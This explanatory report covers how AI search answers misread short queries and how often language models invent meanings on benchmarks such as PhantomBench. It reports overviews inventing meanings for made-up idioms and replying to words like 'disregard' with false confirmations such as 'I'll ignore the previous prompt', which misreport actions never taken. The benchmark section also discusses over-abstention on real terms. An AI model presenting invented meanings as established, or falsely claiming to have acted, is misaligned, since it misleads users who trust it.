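# Invented meanings for unclear search queries: why language models in search products make up interpretations, and when they should answer, ask or decline

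## What does a search product do with a query made of a few keywords?

A web search engine takes a string of words, the query, and returns pages that match it. People often type a keyword query, such as "mercury", "falafel" or "restaurants new york", which leaves out the grammar that would show what they are asking. For roughly a quarter of a century, search engines normally responded to these queries with a ranked list of links.

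In May 2024 Google began to put AI Overviews above the list of results on some pages. These are short texts written by a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of writing to predict the next word. A year later Google launched AI Mode, a chat version of search in which people can ask follow-up questions. Microsoft and OpenAI have chatbots that search the web before they write. All of these produce generated search answers. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, call the overviews arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI, with more than two billion users by Google's count.

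An unclear query causes more problems for a generated answer than for a list of search results. Given the query "mercury", the model may explain the planet when the user meant the metal. It may also invent a meaning and a history for a saying that the user made up.

### Why people type keywords, and why a list of links can cope

Liz Reid, who heads Google Search, describes keyword searching as translation that users once had to do themselves. In an April 2026 podcast interview reported by the trade site PPC Land, she imagined a person looking for an inexpensive table for five, with a vegan and children in the party. That person would type "restaurants in New York" and leave out the other details because they did not trust a search engine to use them. Reid calls this way of writing queries "keywordese" and says people now use it less. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes,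 query shifts, and AI slop* quotes her as saying that people no longer take their need and "translate it to what the computer understands".

In Reid's example, a person who searches for "falafel" may want a definition, a recipe, a nearby restaurant or the nutritional values. Each of these is a reading of the query. A reading is one possible meaning of a query, including what the user wants done. A query is ambiguous when it has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers.

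A ranked list of links can cover several interpretations of a query. Ten links for "mercury" can include the planet, the metal, the Roman god and a singer with that surname. Google chooses and orders the links, but the user decides which interpretation to follow, and someone who wanted the metal loses only a second or two skipping the planet. A list can also cover just one interpretation. Joe Weisenthal, one of Reid's interviewers, complained that when he looks up somebody who has just made the news, all ten results are articles from the past day and none explains who the person is. Even then, the user can quickly see from the headlines which interpretation the search engine chose.

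A generated answer is a single piece of prose, which could open with several meanings, as a dictionary entry does. But Google says its overviews are meant to help people get the gist of a topic quickly, and giving the gist normally requires choosing one topic first.

### From query to generated answer

Google has outlined the main steps. The query "mercury" can illustrate them, though the details of the example are guesses about one possible run.

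Google's systems first determine whether to show an overview. *AI features and your website*, Google's guide for site owners, says that overviews appear only when they are "additive to classic Search", which they often are not. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the company must have high confidence in the quality of the response, and that it tries not to show overviews for "uncommon or nonsensical searches", where the web may have little good material. In the April interview, Weisenthal's co-host, Tracy Alloway, told Reid that "Corgi" brings up links, while "What is a Corgi?" brings up an overview. Reid answered that the question mark is not the cause, and that Google learns from users' behaviour which searches benefit from an overview, much as it learned when to show the weather.

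Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to measure. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and recorded which ones brought up an overview. The overall rate was 13.7%. For queries that began with a question word such as "how", "what" or "is", it was 64.7%; for all others, 9.5%. Among those others, the rate depended on length:

| Words in the query (non-questions) | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
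|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,941 | 9.9% |
| 2 | 22,939 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 12,746 | 12.6% |
| 4 | 6,305 | 17.0% |
| 5 | 2,139 | 18.5% |
| 6 or more | 1,125 | 38.7% |

Most keyword queries therefore get no generated answer. They are so common, however, that 4,867 of the 7,583 overviews in the sample (64%) answered queries that were not questions. Half of the searches concerned sport, which may explain the dip at two words, since players and teams tend to have two-word names. All of the searches came from one location in the United States. Xu and colleagues classified queries by their first word, so a search for a made-up saying in the form "X meaning" counts as a non-question, and the published rates do not show how often searches of that form trigger an overview.

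If "mercury" is typical of one-word queries, it brings up an overview about one time in ten. When it does, the model may write searches of its own, a technique that Google calls query fan-out. In its guide to generative AI features, which PPC Land dates to 15 May 2026, Google gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model searches for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn" at the same time. According to Search Engine Journal, Nikola Todorovic, a director at Google Search, said on a company podcast that the system splits the query, fetches results for each part and then combines them into one answer.

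The lawn question is long and has one subject, but "mercury" is a single word with several meanings. The model might search for "planet Mercury facts", "mercury poisoning symptoms" and "Mercury Roman god", or it might write three searches about the planet. Google's guides contain no rule for how the model should divide its searches among different meanings. This is probably the most important gap here, because the later steps can only use the results these searches return.

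The system then fetches web pages and gives them to the model before it writes. Google says that the pages come from its ordinary search index through its ordinary ranking systems, with help from the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things. But Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that overviews cited did not appear among the first-page results for the same search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its ruling on remedies in the antitrust case against Google, described FastSearch, a tool Google uses to supply its Gemini models with web results. FastSearch is quicker than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality. The court was describing Gemini models in general, and Google does not state in its guides whether AI Overviews use FastSearch.

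Then a customised Gemini model writes the text. Google says it built the overviews to show only information that top web results back up. This helps prevent false statements but does little to prevent a wrong reading of the query. If every page retrieved is about the planet Mercury, the model can write an accurate, well-sourced paragraph about the planet for someone who has just broken a thermometer. Google's *AI Overviews*, a May 2024 post about the feature's early errors, lists "misinterpreting queries" among the usual reasons for a bad overview.

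Finally, the product adds links. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one, and the median was eight. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while the response is still being generated, so a link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page.

AI Mode follows similar steps, but the first is looser. When Google introduced it, the company said that it would give a generated response to far more queries than AI Overviews did and fall back on plain links where confidence was low. If either product describes the planet Mercury to a person who meant another mercury, that person cannot tell whether the error came from the model's own searches, the ranking of the pages or the writing.

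### Four problems that look alike

Short queries go wrong for different reasons, and a cure for one can be useless for another.

The one-word query "Mercury" is ambiguous. It has several real meanings, with good pages for each, and the only problem is that it is unclear which one the user meant. Asking the user or setting out the main meanings would resolve this.

A query can have one meaning and still lack the detail the product needs to answer it well. "Mercury thermometer disposal" is clear, but disposal rules depend on where the user lives. Reid's "restaurants in New York" is also clear, but it leaves out the vegan and the children. A general answer to such queries may be correct but not much help.

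The saying in the query "never lend mercury a ladder meaning" was made up for this example and has no established meaning, so there is no right reading to find. The word "meaning" carries a presupposition, an assumption built into the query, that the saying exists and that people use it to convey something. If a model answers as though this were true, it has to produce an invented meaning, which is a made-up explanation presented as established. The alternative is abstention, which means not giving the requested answer and saying, for instance, that no record of the phrase turned up. Users can't easily catch an invented meaning because they have nothing to compare it with, whereas someone who wanted the metal sees at once that the text is about a planet. A phrase that no web page records may still be a family joke or local slang, with a meaning that the product has no way to know.

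The remaining problem is that the product can mistake what the user wants done. A customer of a company called Mercury types the name to reach its login page and gets an essay on the company's history. The product identified the right Mercury but explained the company when it should have found the page. It can also reply to a query as a chatbot would reply to a remark, when the user wanted a definition. Google (2024) makes a similar distinction in its guidelines for search raters, which have separate headings for queries with multiple meanings and for user intent.

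What evidence can show depends on these distinctions. Questions about how often models invent meanings, why they do it and whether retrieval prevents it concern phrases with no established meaning. Whether a model notices that a query is open, and asks, concerns ambiguity and missing detail. A model could be good at that and still explain the ladder. Public reports of product failures mix made-up sayings with mistaken tasks. Whether a product should answer, ask or decline, and how it should word the reply, depends on which of the four it faces, which can be hard to tell from a few keywords.

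### Longer queries, and one box for everything

Much of this problem would disappear if people stopped typing keywords, and Google's figures for 2026 suggest some movement in that direction. According to Google's *How people are using AI Mode in the U.S.*, the average AI Mode query is three times as long as a traditional search query, and follow-up queries in the United States have grown by more than 40% a month on average. The most common first words are "what", "how", "I", "is" and "can". *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (Mohan, 2026) reports that AI Mode has more than a billion monthly users worldwide and that the number of queries has more than doubled every quarter since launch.

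All of this is internal company data, and most of it consists of growth rates and averages without the totals behind them. An average can triple while many searches are still one word long, and Mohan reports growth in both short and long queries. People may also choose AI Mode because they want a long conversation, so its average is weak evidence about the ordinary results page. Keywords are still very common. According to figures from the analytics firm Datos, cited by the New Zealand Marketing Association, six-word queries made up 6.3% of US desktop searches in March 2026 and seven-word queries 4.4%. In the trending searches that Xu and colleagues collected, 52% had one or two words.

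On 19 May 2026, Google redesigned its search box to better handle the long queries that people bring to chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Revamps Search for AI Era, Debuts Coding Tools* (2026). The box expands as the user types and accepts files, images and videos, but it still accepts one-word queries such as "mercury". Users can ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in a conversation in AI Mode, according to Google's *A new era for AI Search*. They can choose a Web filter after searching to see only links, but they cannot turn the overviews off, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*.

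The same box therefore receives both search terms and chat messages, and a short input can be either. Sometimes the conversation makes the meaning clear, as when "mercury" follows a question about the planets. But Google has warned that AI Mode may also carry context over between questions that the user meant to keep separate. If the user types "mercury" again an hour later, asking about a thermometer, AI Mode could still interpret it as the planet. A search term can also be mistaken for a command. Within weeks of the redesign, AI Overviews responded to the single word "ignore" as if it were an order. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," Reid said in June, in a second podcast interview that PPC Land covered.

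## What have search products done with phrases and words they misread?

The reply to "ignore" was one of several misreadings by Google's AI features that users made public in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025, people found that they could type a made-up saying into Google, followed by the word "meaning", and get a confident explanation. In May and June 2026, AI Overviews answered dictionary searches, and then affectionate phrases, as though the user were chatting. Other reports concern false statements about people and businesses, where it is harder to tell whether Google's model confused one thing with another or made something up.

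### Made-up sayings, April 2025

The author Meaghan Wilson-Anastasios seems to have been the first to notice Google inventing a meaning for a phrase. She asked it what "peanut butter platform heels" meant, according to Tangermann's *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The overview described the phrase as a reference to a scientific experiment that used peanut butter to show how diamonds form under high pressure. She posted about it on Threads, and other people began to try their own phrases.

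The most widely repeated example was "you can't lick a badger twice", which Greg Jenner posted on Bluesky. The overview called it an idiom meaning "you can't trick or deceive someone a second time after they've been tricked once", then described it as a warning that people seldom fall for the same trick again.

Journalists and bloggers then repeated the experiment. Engadget staff tried five phrases for *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, searched for "A swan won't prevent a hurricane meaning". Aftermath's *AI Has Come For The Horse In The Hospital* adds a phrase from the writer Albert Burneko. Tangermann tried several, including one built from his own name.

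| Made-up phrase | Meaning given in the overview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| You can't golf without a fish | Golf needs the right equipment, and a ball might look like a fish | Engadget |
| You can't open a peanut butter jar with two left feet | You can't do something that takes skill or dexterity | Engadget |
| You can't marry pizza | Marriage is a commitment between two people | Engadget |
| Rope won't pull a dead fish | Force alone fails without cooperation or a natural progression | Engadget |
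| Eat the biggest chalupa first | Start with the largest part of a challenge or a meal | Engadget |
| A swan won't prevent a hurricane | Some events are too powerful for one person to stop | Willison |
| Ask a six-headed mouse, get a three-legged stool | A wrong question or an unqualified adviser leads to a useless answer | Aftermath |
| Never wash a rabbit in a cabbage | Bathing rabbits is unnecessary and may harm them | Tangermann |
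| If you don't love me at my Victor, you don't deserve me at my Tangermann | Someone who can't love you at your lowest doesn't deserve you at your best | Tangermann |

Willison's overview went on to explain what the swan and the hurricane each stood for, and it included two links. One led to an October 2024 LinkedIn article whose title connected Hurricane Milton with a "black swan event", meaning a rare event that nobody expected. The other led to *Coping with Black Swans*, a 2014 piece in the magazine Carrier Management. Both pages shared words with the query, but neither could explain the saying, because Willison had just invented it. He complained that the links made the text look more credible than it was.

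A results page could contain evidence against its own overview. When a writer tested some fake phrases for Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google's overview explained them confidently, while the same page showed that Google had found no results for the exact string.

Google replied on 24 April in a statement to Android Authority. It said that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and sometimes also show an overview "in an effort to provide helpful context". The false premise here is that the saying exists. Google repeated that it designs overviews to reflect top web results, and said they were about as accurate as Featured Snippets, the web page excerpts it displays above other results. It also called some of these searches data voids, meaning that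 few or no reliable web pages cover them, and said it had rolled out improvements to keep overviews from appearing for them.

The statement only partly fits the sayings. No web page could support the meaning of a phrase that someone had just made up. An overall accuracy rate is also a poor guide to how the model handles made-up phrases, which must be a tiny share of all searches. According to Android Authority, Google expected the improvements to keep misleading or satirical content out of overviews. Such content led to the 2024 advice to put glue on pizza, which Google (2024) traced to discussion forums. No one has shown that the badger explanation came from a joke page, so Google's model probably composed it from the words of the phrase. Google could prevent this by withholding the overview, but not by filtering web pages better.

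Tangermann points out that Google began limiting overviews for nonsensical queries in 2024, but they still appeared for the sayings of April 2025. Even after the later improvements, Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, reported in October 2026 that overviews still often appear when Google can't match a query to specific pages, though some now suggest that the user made a typo.

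### How much of an explanation was false?

These explanations have some merit. Every real saying was new once, and people who come across a phrase that no dictionary lists, in song lyrics or a message from a friend, may well want a sensible guess at what it means. Engadget made fun of the overviews but called the badger text "a logical attempt to explain the idiom". It objected to the model's assumption that the phrase was an established one.

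The badger text contains both a guess and a false statement. The guess is that licking a badger stands for tricking somebody. That is reasonable, but "lick" can also mean "beat", so the phrase might mean that a tough opponent loses only once. There is no record of people using the phrase that could settle which reading is right. The false statement is that the phrase is an "idiom", which implies that English speakers use it and agree on its meaning. A user could take the guess as a creative interpretation and still wrongly believe that the phrase is an established saying.

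Some of the overviews used cautious wording about what a phrase meant, but not about whether it was a real saying. The one about Tangermann's name used "suggests" for its point about relationships and "presumably" for its claim that the "Victor" phase is the less appealing one. That interpretation was quite good, since the phrase copies a familiar pattern about loving people at their worst and at their best. But the overview began by calling the phrase a "quote", with no hint that nobody had ever said it.

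In the rabbit example, the overview mixed facts with a false claim. It correctly explained that rabbits keep themselves clean and that bathing can stress them and strip natural oils from their fur. But it falsely claimed that people give this advice by telling each other not to wash a rabbit in a cabbage, and it did not explain the cabbage. The accurate information may make the whole text seem reliable, much as Willison thought the links did.

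The defence fails for "peanut butter platform heels". That overview made a historical claim, that the phrase came from an experiment with peanut butter and diamonds, and offered no reading of the words that users could judge for themselves. Even if the experiment was real, it could be unrelated to the phrase about shoes.

Tangermann's article also shows two different explanations of "the bicycle eats first". In one, the phrase is a humorous idiom that tells cyclists to look after their nutrition, particularly carbohydrates. In the other, it is a metaphor for mastering balance and movement before more complex skills. Both are acceptable as guesses, but they can't both be right about what an established expression means, and a user who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

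The harm depends on who is asking. Wilson-Anastasios, Willison and the journalists knew or suspected that their phrases were nonsense, so the overviews did not deceive them. Android Authority was concerned about people who use Google to check a quotation or find something they only partly remember. Someone who has garbled a real proverb needs to learn that nobody says it that way, and an explanation of the garbled version confirms the mistake. The problem also occurs in searches without the word "meaning". Willison had previously caught an overview treating *Encanto 2*, a film sequel that did not exist, as real.

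### Words taken as commands, May 2026

The failures of May 2026 involved ordinary English words with well-known meanings. According to 9to5Google, before AI Overviews, a search for a single word would bring up a definition in Google's dictionary box or a snippet from another site. Overviews later began providing many of these definitions. On 22 May, three days after Google presented its redesigned search box, a user on X posted the result of a search for "disregard". Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) quotes the reply as "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh."

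Other people got different wording. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) gives the reply as "Understood. Message disregarded". Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* (2026) quotes one that began "No problem at all" and invited further questions. Between them, the reports list "ignore", "dismiss", "stop", "cancel", "forget", "remember", "start" and "finished" as words that could trigger the same behaviour. It also happened in AI Mode, which replied that it had stopped the current action when a Tom's Guide editor tried "cancel" and "stop".

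That reply was false as well as unhelpful, because a person looking up a word has no action in progress to stop. Similarly, when "disregard" is the first search, there is no previous prompt to ignore. The model mistook the word for an instruction and then generated a confirmation that it had followed the instruction.

Someone who types only "disregard" into Google could mean it as a command, but is much more likely to be looking the word up. In the comments under the MacRumors article, one reader argued that nothing was broken, since the chatbot did as it was told and the ordinary results still appeared below. Another had the better case, replying that this would be fine in a chatbot but that they had typed the word into Google to search the web. Android Authority also found that adding "definition" to the word did not help. "Disregard definition" is clearly a request for a meaning, so an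 unclear query cannot be the whole explanation.

The mistake was easy to notice and get around. Links to online dictionaries remained on the page, though users had to scroll past the overview and a large blank space to reach them. MacRumors ran the same search on Kagi, a rival search engine, and got the definition immediately. Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) called the mistake less serious than the advice to put glue on pizza.

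Google told the press the same day that it knew AI Overviews were "misinterpreting some action-related queries" and was working on a fix that would roll out soon. A spokesperson told MacRumors that the bug was unrelated to the search changes Google had announced that week.

Reid gave a fuller account on the *AI Inside* podcast of 26 June. According to PPC Land, Google had been extending its definitions and explanations to many more words in many more languages. The system was supposed to explain one of the added words but also treated it as an instruction. Reid said that Google had found and fixed the bug. She also stressed that Google gives extra scrutiny before launch to medical and financial queries, where mistakes are more serious. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) gave the same explanation four days later.

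Reid's account makes sense of the timing. If Google had only recently begun to use overviews for more dictionary searches, words like "ignore" would have reached the model in large numbers for the first time. The account also supports the claim that the redesigned box was not to blame. But it does not explain why the model read these words as commands, even when "definition" appeared beside them. The fault also went beyond dictionary words. Shopifreaks' *Google AI Overviews return garbled chatbot responses* (2026), a newsletter item from 24 May, describes a user who typed "love me" and received "I love you!" and an offer to be their "digital confidante". Using overviews for more dictionary searches does not obviously account for that response.

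### Affectionate replies, June 2026

Three weeks later, on 15 June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) reported a similar case. A Reddit user had searched for "you mean a lot to me", apparently to find out what the phrase implies, and the overview answered "the feeling is mutual". Mehta tried the search himself and got similar results. He then tested other endearing phrases. Some overviews responded with affection, some sensibly explained the phrase, and others suggested songs with a matching title.

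Mehta noticed that the affectionate replies were more likely for generic phrases than for specific sayings or idioms. This fits the earlier cases, in which the model explained "You can't lick a badger twice", which looks like a proverb, and replied to "You mean a lot to me", which looks like a message from one person to another. In both cases the model seems to have responded more to the form of the words than to the fact that someone had entered them in a search engine. Mehta tried only a handful of phrases, so his observation is only a lead to test.

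A person who searches for "you mean a lot to me" may want to know how serious a message they just received is, how to reply to it, or where to find the song. Returning the sentiment meets none of these needs. The same words would more naturally be a remark when typed into a chatbot, so Mehta also tried them on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three thanked him politely, in replies less warm than the search page's. ChatGPT and Claude pointed out that they were only AI systems, as did Gemini's 3.1 Pro model but not its Flash models. Mehta worries about people who become attached to such systems, and the search page's reply was the worst one for them.

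It is unclear whether Google has fixed this problem. Mehta cited the statement from May, reported no new one and wrote that a fix had yet to come. Eleven days later, Reid described the "ignore" bug as fixed. Google may have fixed everything in between. But Reid was talking about dictionary terms, so Google may have fixed only single words and not phrases such as "you mean a lot to me".

### False statements about a person or a business

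A search product can mistake a name in a query for that of a different person or company. In *Who Does Google AI Think You Are?*, Nugent (2025) describes how Google's AI invented a family for a man named Fintan. Some of the supposed relatives came from information about people with similar names, and others had names that appeared in articles mentioning Fintan. Nugent could find no source for the rest.

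Mistaken identity explains only the false relatives taken from people with similar names. When the names came from articles about Fintan, the model had identified him correctly but invented his relationship to other people mentioned there. The names without a source look entirely made up. Better handling of ambiguous names would have removed some of the false relatives, but not all of them. A reader of the overview could not have told which kind of error was behind each name, though someone who opened the articles might have seen that a person named alongside Fintan was not related to him.

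Other errors that look like mistaken identity may be inventions. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes how, one June, people searched for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, and the top result was the phone number of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell's husband. He began to receive voicemails about erratic drivers. Mitchell says that his number appeared nowhere else on the internet, and she concludes that Google's AI made it up. This is plausible, though it is hard to prove that a number appears nowhere online. Either way, the query was clear because it named a service and a city and had one correct answer, so asking searchers what they meant would not have helped.

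MediaPost's *Bakery Owner Panicked After AI Overview Hung A Closing Sign* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a search for "Anna Mae's Bakery" produced an overview falsely stating that the shop would close on 31 July. The error could have come from a similarly named bakery that really was closing, an outdated notice or pure invention, and it is impossible to tell which from the claim alone. The query does show a risk in searching only for a name. The person probably wants the bakery's address or opening hours, but because they have not asked anything specific, the model has to choose what to tell them.

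Unlike Google's bad explanations of made-up proverbs, errors of this kind can also hurt people who never made the search. A shop can lose customers, and Mitchell's husband had to deal with calls meant for the police.

### Why these cases do not add up to a rate

A screenshot can show that a product gave a certain response at least once, but not that the next user would get the same one. When Engadget's staff searched in a private browser window in May 2026, Google showed the correct definition the first time and the faulty overview the second. The Tom's Guide writer never saw the fault on his desktop computer. On his phone, "disregard" triggered it and "ignore" and "dismiss" did not, while a colleague found it on his work account but not on his personal one. Because results vary this much, one failed search is weak evidence of how common the failure is, and one successful search after a company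 announces a fix is poor evidence that the fix works.

People also have little reason to post a screenshot of a search that went well. For every published explanation of a made-up saying, there may have been many attempts that returned only links, and nobody counted them, so the failures look more frequent than they are. But the mistakes most likely to mislead people are also the least likely to appear in the press. The April 2025 cases came to light because people tested phrases they knew to be nonsense. Someone who looks up a half-remembered proverb and believes a mistaken explanation doesn't know that anything went wrong, so they don't report it.

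News coverage of a misread query can also change what later searches for it return. Within hours of the first reports about "disregard", Engadget found that a search for the word could bring up a collection of news articles about the bug. The badger saying once had no web pages, but Google can now retrieve the articles about it. A correct overview for that saying today would show that the model can use news coverage of the mistake, so testing whether it still invents meanings requires phrases that nobody has published.

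The cases also don't support a ranking of search products, because they all come from Google. Its overviews reach far more people than any rival's generated answers, so they have more chances to fail in public. MacRumors' comparison with Kagi covered a single word, and Mehta compared Google's overviews with chatbots. Neither comparison shows how Bing, ChatGPT's search feature or Perplexity, another AI search service, would have handled the same phrases.

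Measured accuracy rates avoid some of these problems because they count successes as well as failures. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) covers an analysis of 4,326 Google searches that used questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual accuracy. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Google disputes the results. It says that SimpleQA contains wrong target answers, that the analysis relied on an AI model called HallOumi to mark the responses, and that the questions don't reflect what people search for. The first two objections, if valid, could change the percentages. But even an error-free test would miss the made-up sayings, because it marks responses against a correct answer and a phrase like "you can't marry pizza" has no correct meaning.

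## How often do language models invent a meaning when tested?

A test of invented meanings needs questions with no correct answer, so that any confident explanation counts as a mistake. Three benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, work this way. PhantomBench has questions about technical terms and events that do not exist, FFE-Hallu has questions about whether made-up Persian sayings are real, and BullshitBench consists of nonsense questions in professional language. Failure rates range from a few per cent to more than 90%, depending on the wording of the question as well as the model.

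None of the three uses made-up English sayings like the one about the badger, and their published examples are full questions rather than strings of keywords. They also test language models outside any search product. The rates therefore measure how readily a model treats something nonexistent as real, not how often AI Overviews invent a meaning.

### Terms and events that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 21 models with a set of 62,411 non-existent concepts. Of these, 36,901 are terms, most of them medical or scientific, and the other 25,510 are entities, such as festivals, elections, accidents and books.

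Their program makes a term by replacing half the words of a real one. The new words come from other real terms or from blends of two words. For example, it blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". It makes an entity by joining a common piece of a name to a rarer phrase from the same category. For example, it joined "Methods in", which often appears in conference names, to "Intelligent Human" to make "Methods in Intelligent Human".

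Jung and Gonen then searched Dolma for every result. Dolma is a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, code and academic papers. They discarded any result that appeared there even once, in any of four capitalisation styles.

This filter is strict, but it can't prove that a term doesn't exist. Dolma stops in 2023, and no collection contains everything people say or write. Some of the terms also have a fairly obvious meaning even if nobody uses them. For example, a doctor could guess what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean, because levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Jung and Gonen count any information about a non-existent concept as a hallucination, but a model that explains this term as a skin reaction to levamisole has made a reasonable guess. Its mistake is to present the guess as an established diagnosis.

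### What counts as a hallucination

The hallucination rate (HR) is the share of responses that do not abstain:

HR = (1/N) × Σ 1[Abstain(rᵢ) = False]

Here N is the number of questions and rᵢ is the response to question i. The part after the Σ equals 1 if the response does not abstain and 0 if it does, so the sum counts the failures. If a model explains 334 of 1,000 fake terms as though they were real, its hallucination rate is 33.4%.

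Everything depends on what counts as abstaining, and Jung and Gonen define it broadly. They sort abstentions into five types, which the badger saying can illustrate:

| Type | What the response does | How it might look for "you can't lick a badger twice" |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Admits to not knowing the term | "I can't confirm that this is a real saying" |
| Alternative | Assumes a mistake and explains something similar | "You may be thinking of 'once bitten, twice shy'" |
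| Context | Asks for more information | "Where did you come across this?" |
| Decompose | Breaks the term into parts and guesses | "If 'lick' means 'trick' here, it could mean..." |
| Presume | Declines to answer the question but treats the term as real | "This saying has no known date of origin" |

A guess therefore counts as abstention if the model makes clear that it is guessing. That seems right for a search product, since the objection to the badger overview was that it called the phrase an idiom. Leaving the "presume" type out of the hallucination rate is harder to defend, because someone who reads that a saying has no known date of origin will still believe that the saying exists. The rate may therefore understate how often a response would mislead a user. However, Jung and Gonen found this type more often with common, real terms, where it does no harm.

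The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash classified which responses abstained. To check its classifications, Jung and Gonen had four people, one of them an author, label 120 responses. The model's labels agreed with the rest of the group's at least as well as any individual's did. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the models under test, so it classified its own answers.

### "Does it exist?" and "What does it mean?"

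Jung and Gonen tested six small open models on the full set. The average hallucination rate was 16.2% when they asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. These averages weight the 17 source lists equally, so 300 made-up natural disasters count as much as 28,347 medical terms.

They also tested larger models and Google's Gemini on a sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. These are some of the hallucination rates, in per cent:

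| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.91 | 9.06 | 4.00 | 15.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.34 | 26.42 | 7.41 | 7.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.74 | 33.21 | 22.25 | 33.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.83 | 35.00 | 29.33 | 28.59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.85 | 50.94 | 8.00 | 23.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.47 | 54.62 | 17.09 | 47.83 |
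| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.06 | 54.77 | 4.68 | 61.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.35 | 66.96 | 15.20 | 66.84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.30 | 87.26 | 47.50 | 85.99 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difference most clearly. It accepted only 2.83% of the terms (about 30) as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 35.00% (about 371) when asked what they meant. The terms were the same both times, so the model explained at least 341 terms that it had not accepted as real.

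Searches like "never lend mercury a ladder meaning" resemble the question about meaning, so a user who wants to know whether a saying is real would do better to ask that directly, at least with most of these models. This doesn't help with Gemini 2.5 Pro on entities, where the two rates are almost the same.

The question's assumption that the term exists cannot be the only reason the models fail. "When did X first emerge?" makes the same assumption, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on only 2.26% of the terms when Jung and Gonen asked about dates. They suggest that a date is a narrow kind of answer, while a question about meaning allows many plausible ones. Consistent with this, the models also did worse on questions about a term's linguistic origin, its uses and its relation to other terms than on questions about dates and places. People who look up an unfamiliar saying often want to know where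 it came from, and models may invent answers to that question too.

### Which models do better, and at what cost

On the full set, the hallucination rate averaged over questions about existence, meaning, date and place was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Both are small models that thousands of people use, and someone who tried only one of them could conclude that the problem was rare or very common, depending on the model.

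Size does not explain the difference. The "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate for the meaning of terms fell from 22.76% with 1.7 billion parameters to 8.02% with 14 billion, then rose to 13.68% with 32 billion. The rate nearly doubled between the two Llama models, from 26.42% with 8 billion parameters to 50.94% with 70 billion.

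Specialised training gave mixed results. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated on 47.22% of questions about fake medical terms, against 90.13% for the ordinary model of the same size. But two specialised versions of Mistral did worse than the original. The legal one, SaulLM, hallucinated on 89.69% of questions about fake legal terms, against 63.79% for the original.

The two reasoning models in the table, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, write out intermediate steps before they answer. They did well on existence and badly on meaning. More reasoning seemed to help GPT-OSS, whose rate for the meaning of terms fell from 54.77% at the low setting to 41.01% at the medium. But at the medium setting it ran out of space before finishing about a fifth of these answers, and Jung and Gonen left the unfinished ones out. If the model tended to run out of space on terms it would otherwise have explained,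 leaving those answers out could account for the drop.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% but would be useless. Jung and Gonen therefore also tested the models on real terms. They found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which abstained most often on fake terms, also tended to abstain more than other models on common real ones. Some of their apparent caution is over-abstention, which means declining when a good answer was available.

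Rare terms make this trade-off harder because models that often abstain on fake terms also tend to abstain on rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on fake terms and on real terms that appeared no more than 15 times in the Dolma training corpus. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the correlation between the two rates was 0.755 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.322 for fake and common terms. A search product could therefore refuse to explain regional slang because it looks as unfamiliar as a made-up saying.

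Even when a model abstains, its response can contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand. In 23, the model then made specific claims about something related, and 11 of those responses, or 17.2% of the small sample, contained false information. In one example, they asked for the location of a made-up "Delta Air train crash". Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then described a 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had briefly grounded a Delta plane. A user could easily take the denial as a sign that the rest was reliable.

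Most of the models in PhantomBench are old by 2026 standards. Jung and Gonen chose the six small ones because they were the most downloaded in their families in April 2026, so people still use them, but several already had successors. Of the models tested, the Gemini 2.5 models are probably the closest to those behind Google's search products, but Google has since moved to newer generations. Jung and Gonen also note that web search, which these tests did not include, often helps models abstain.

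### Made-up sayings in Persian

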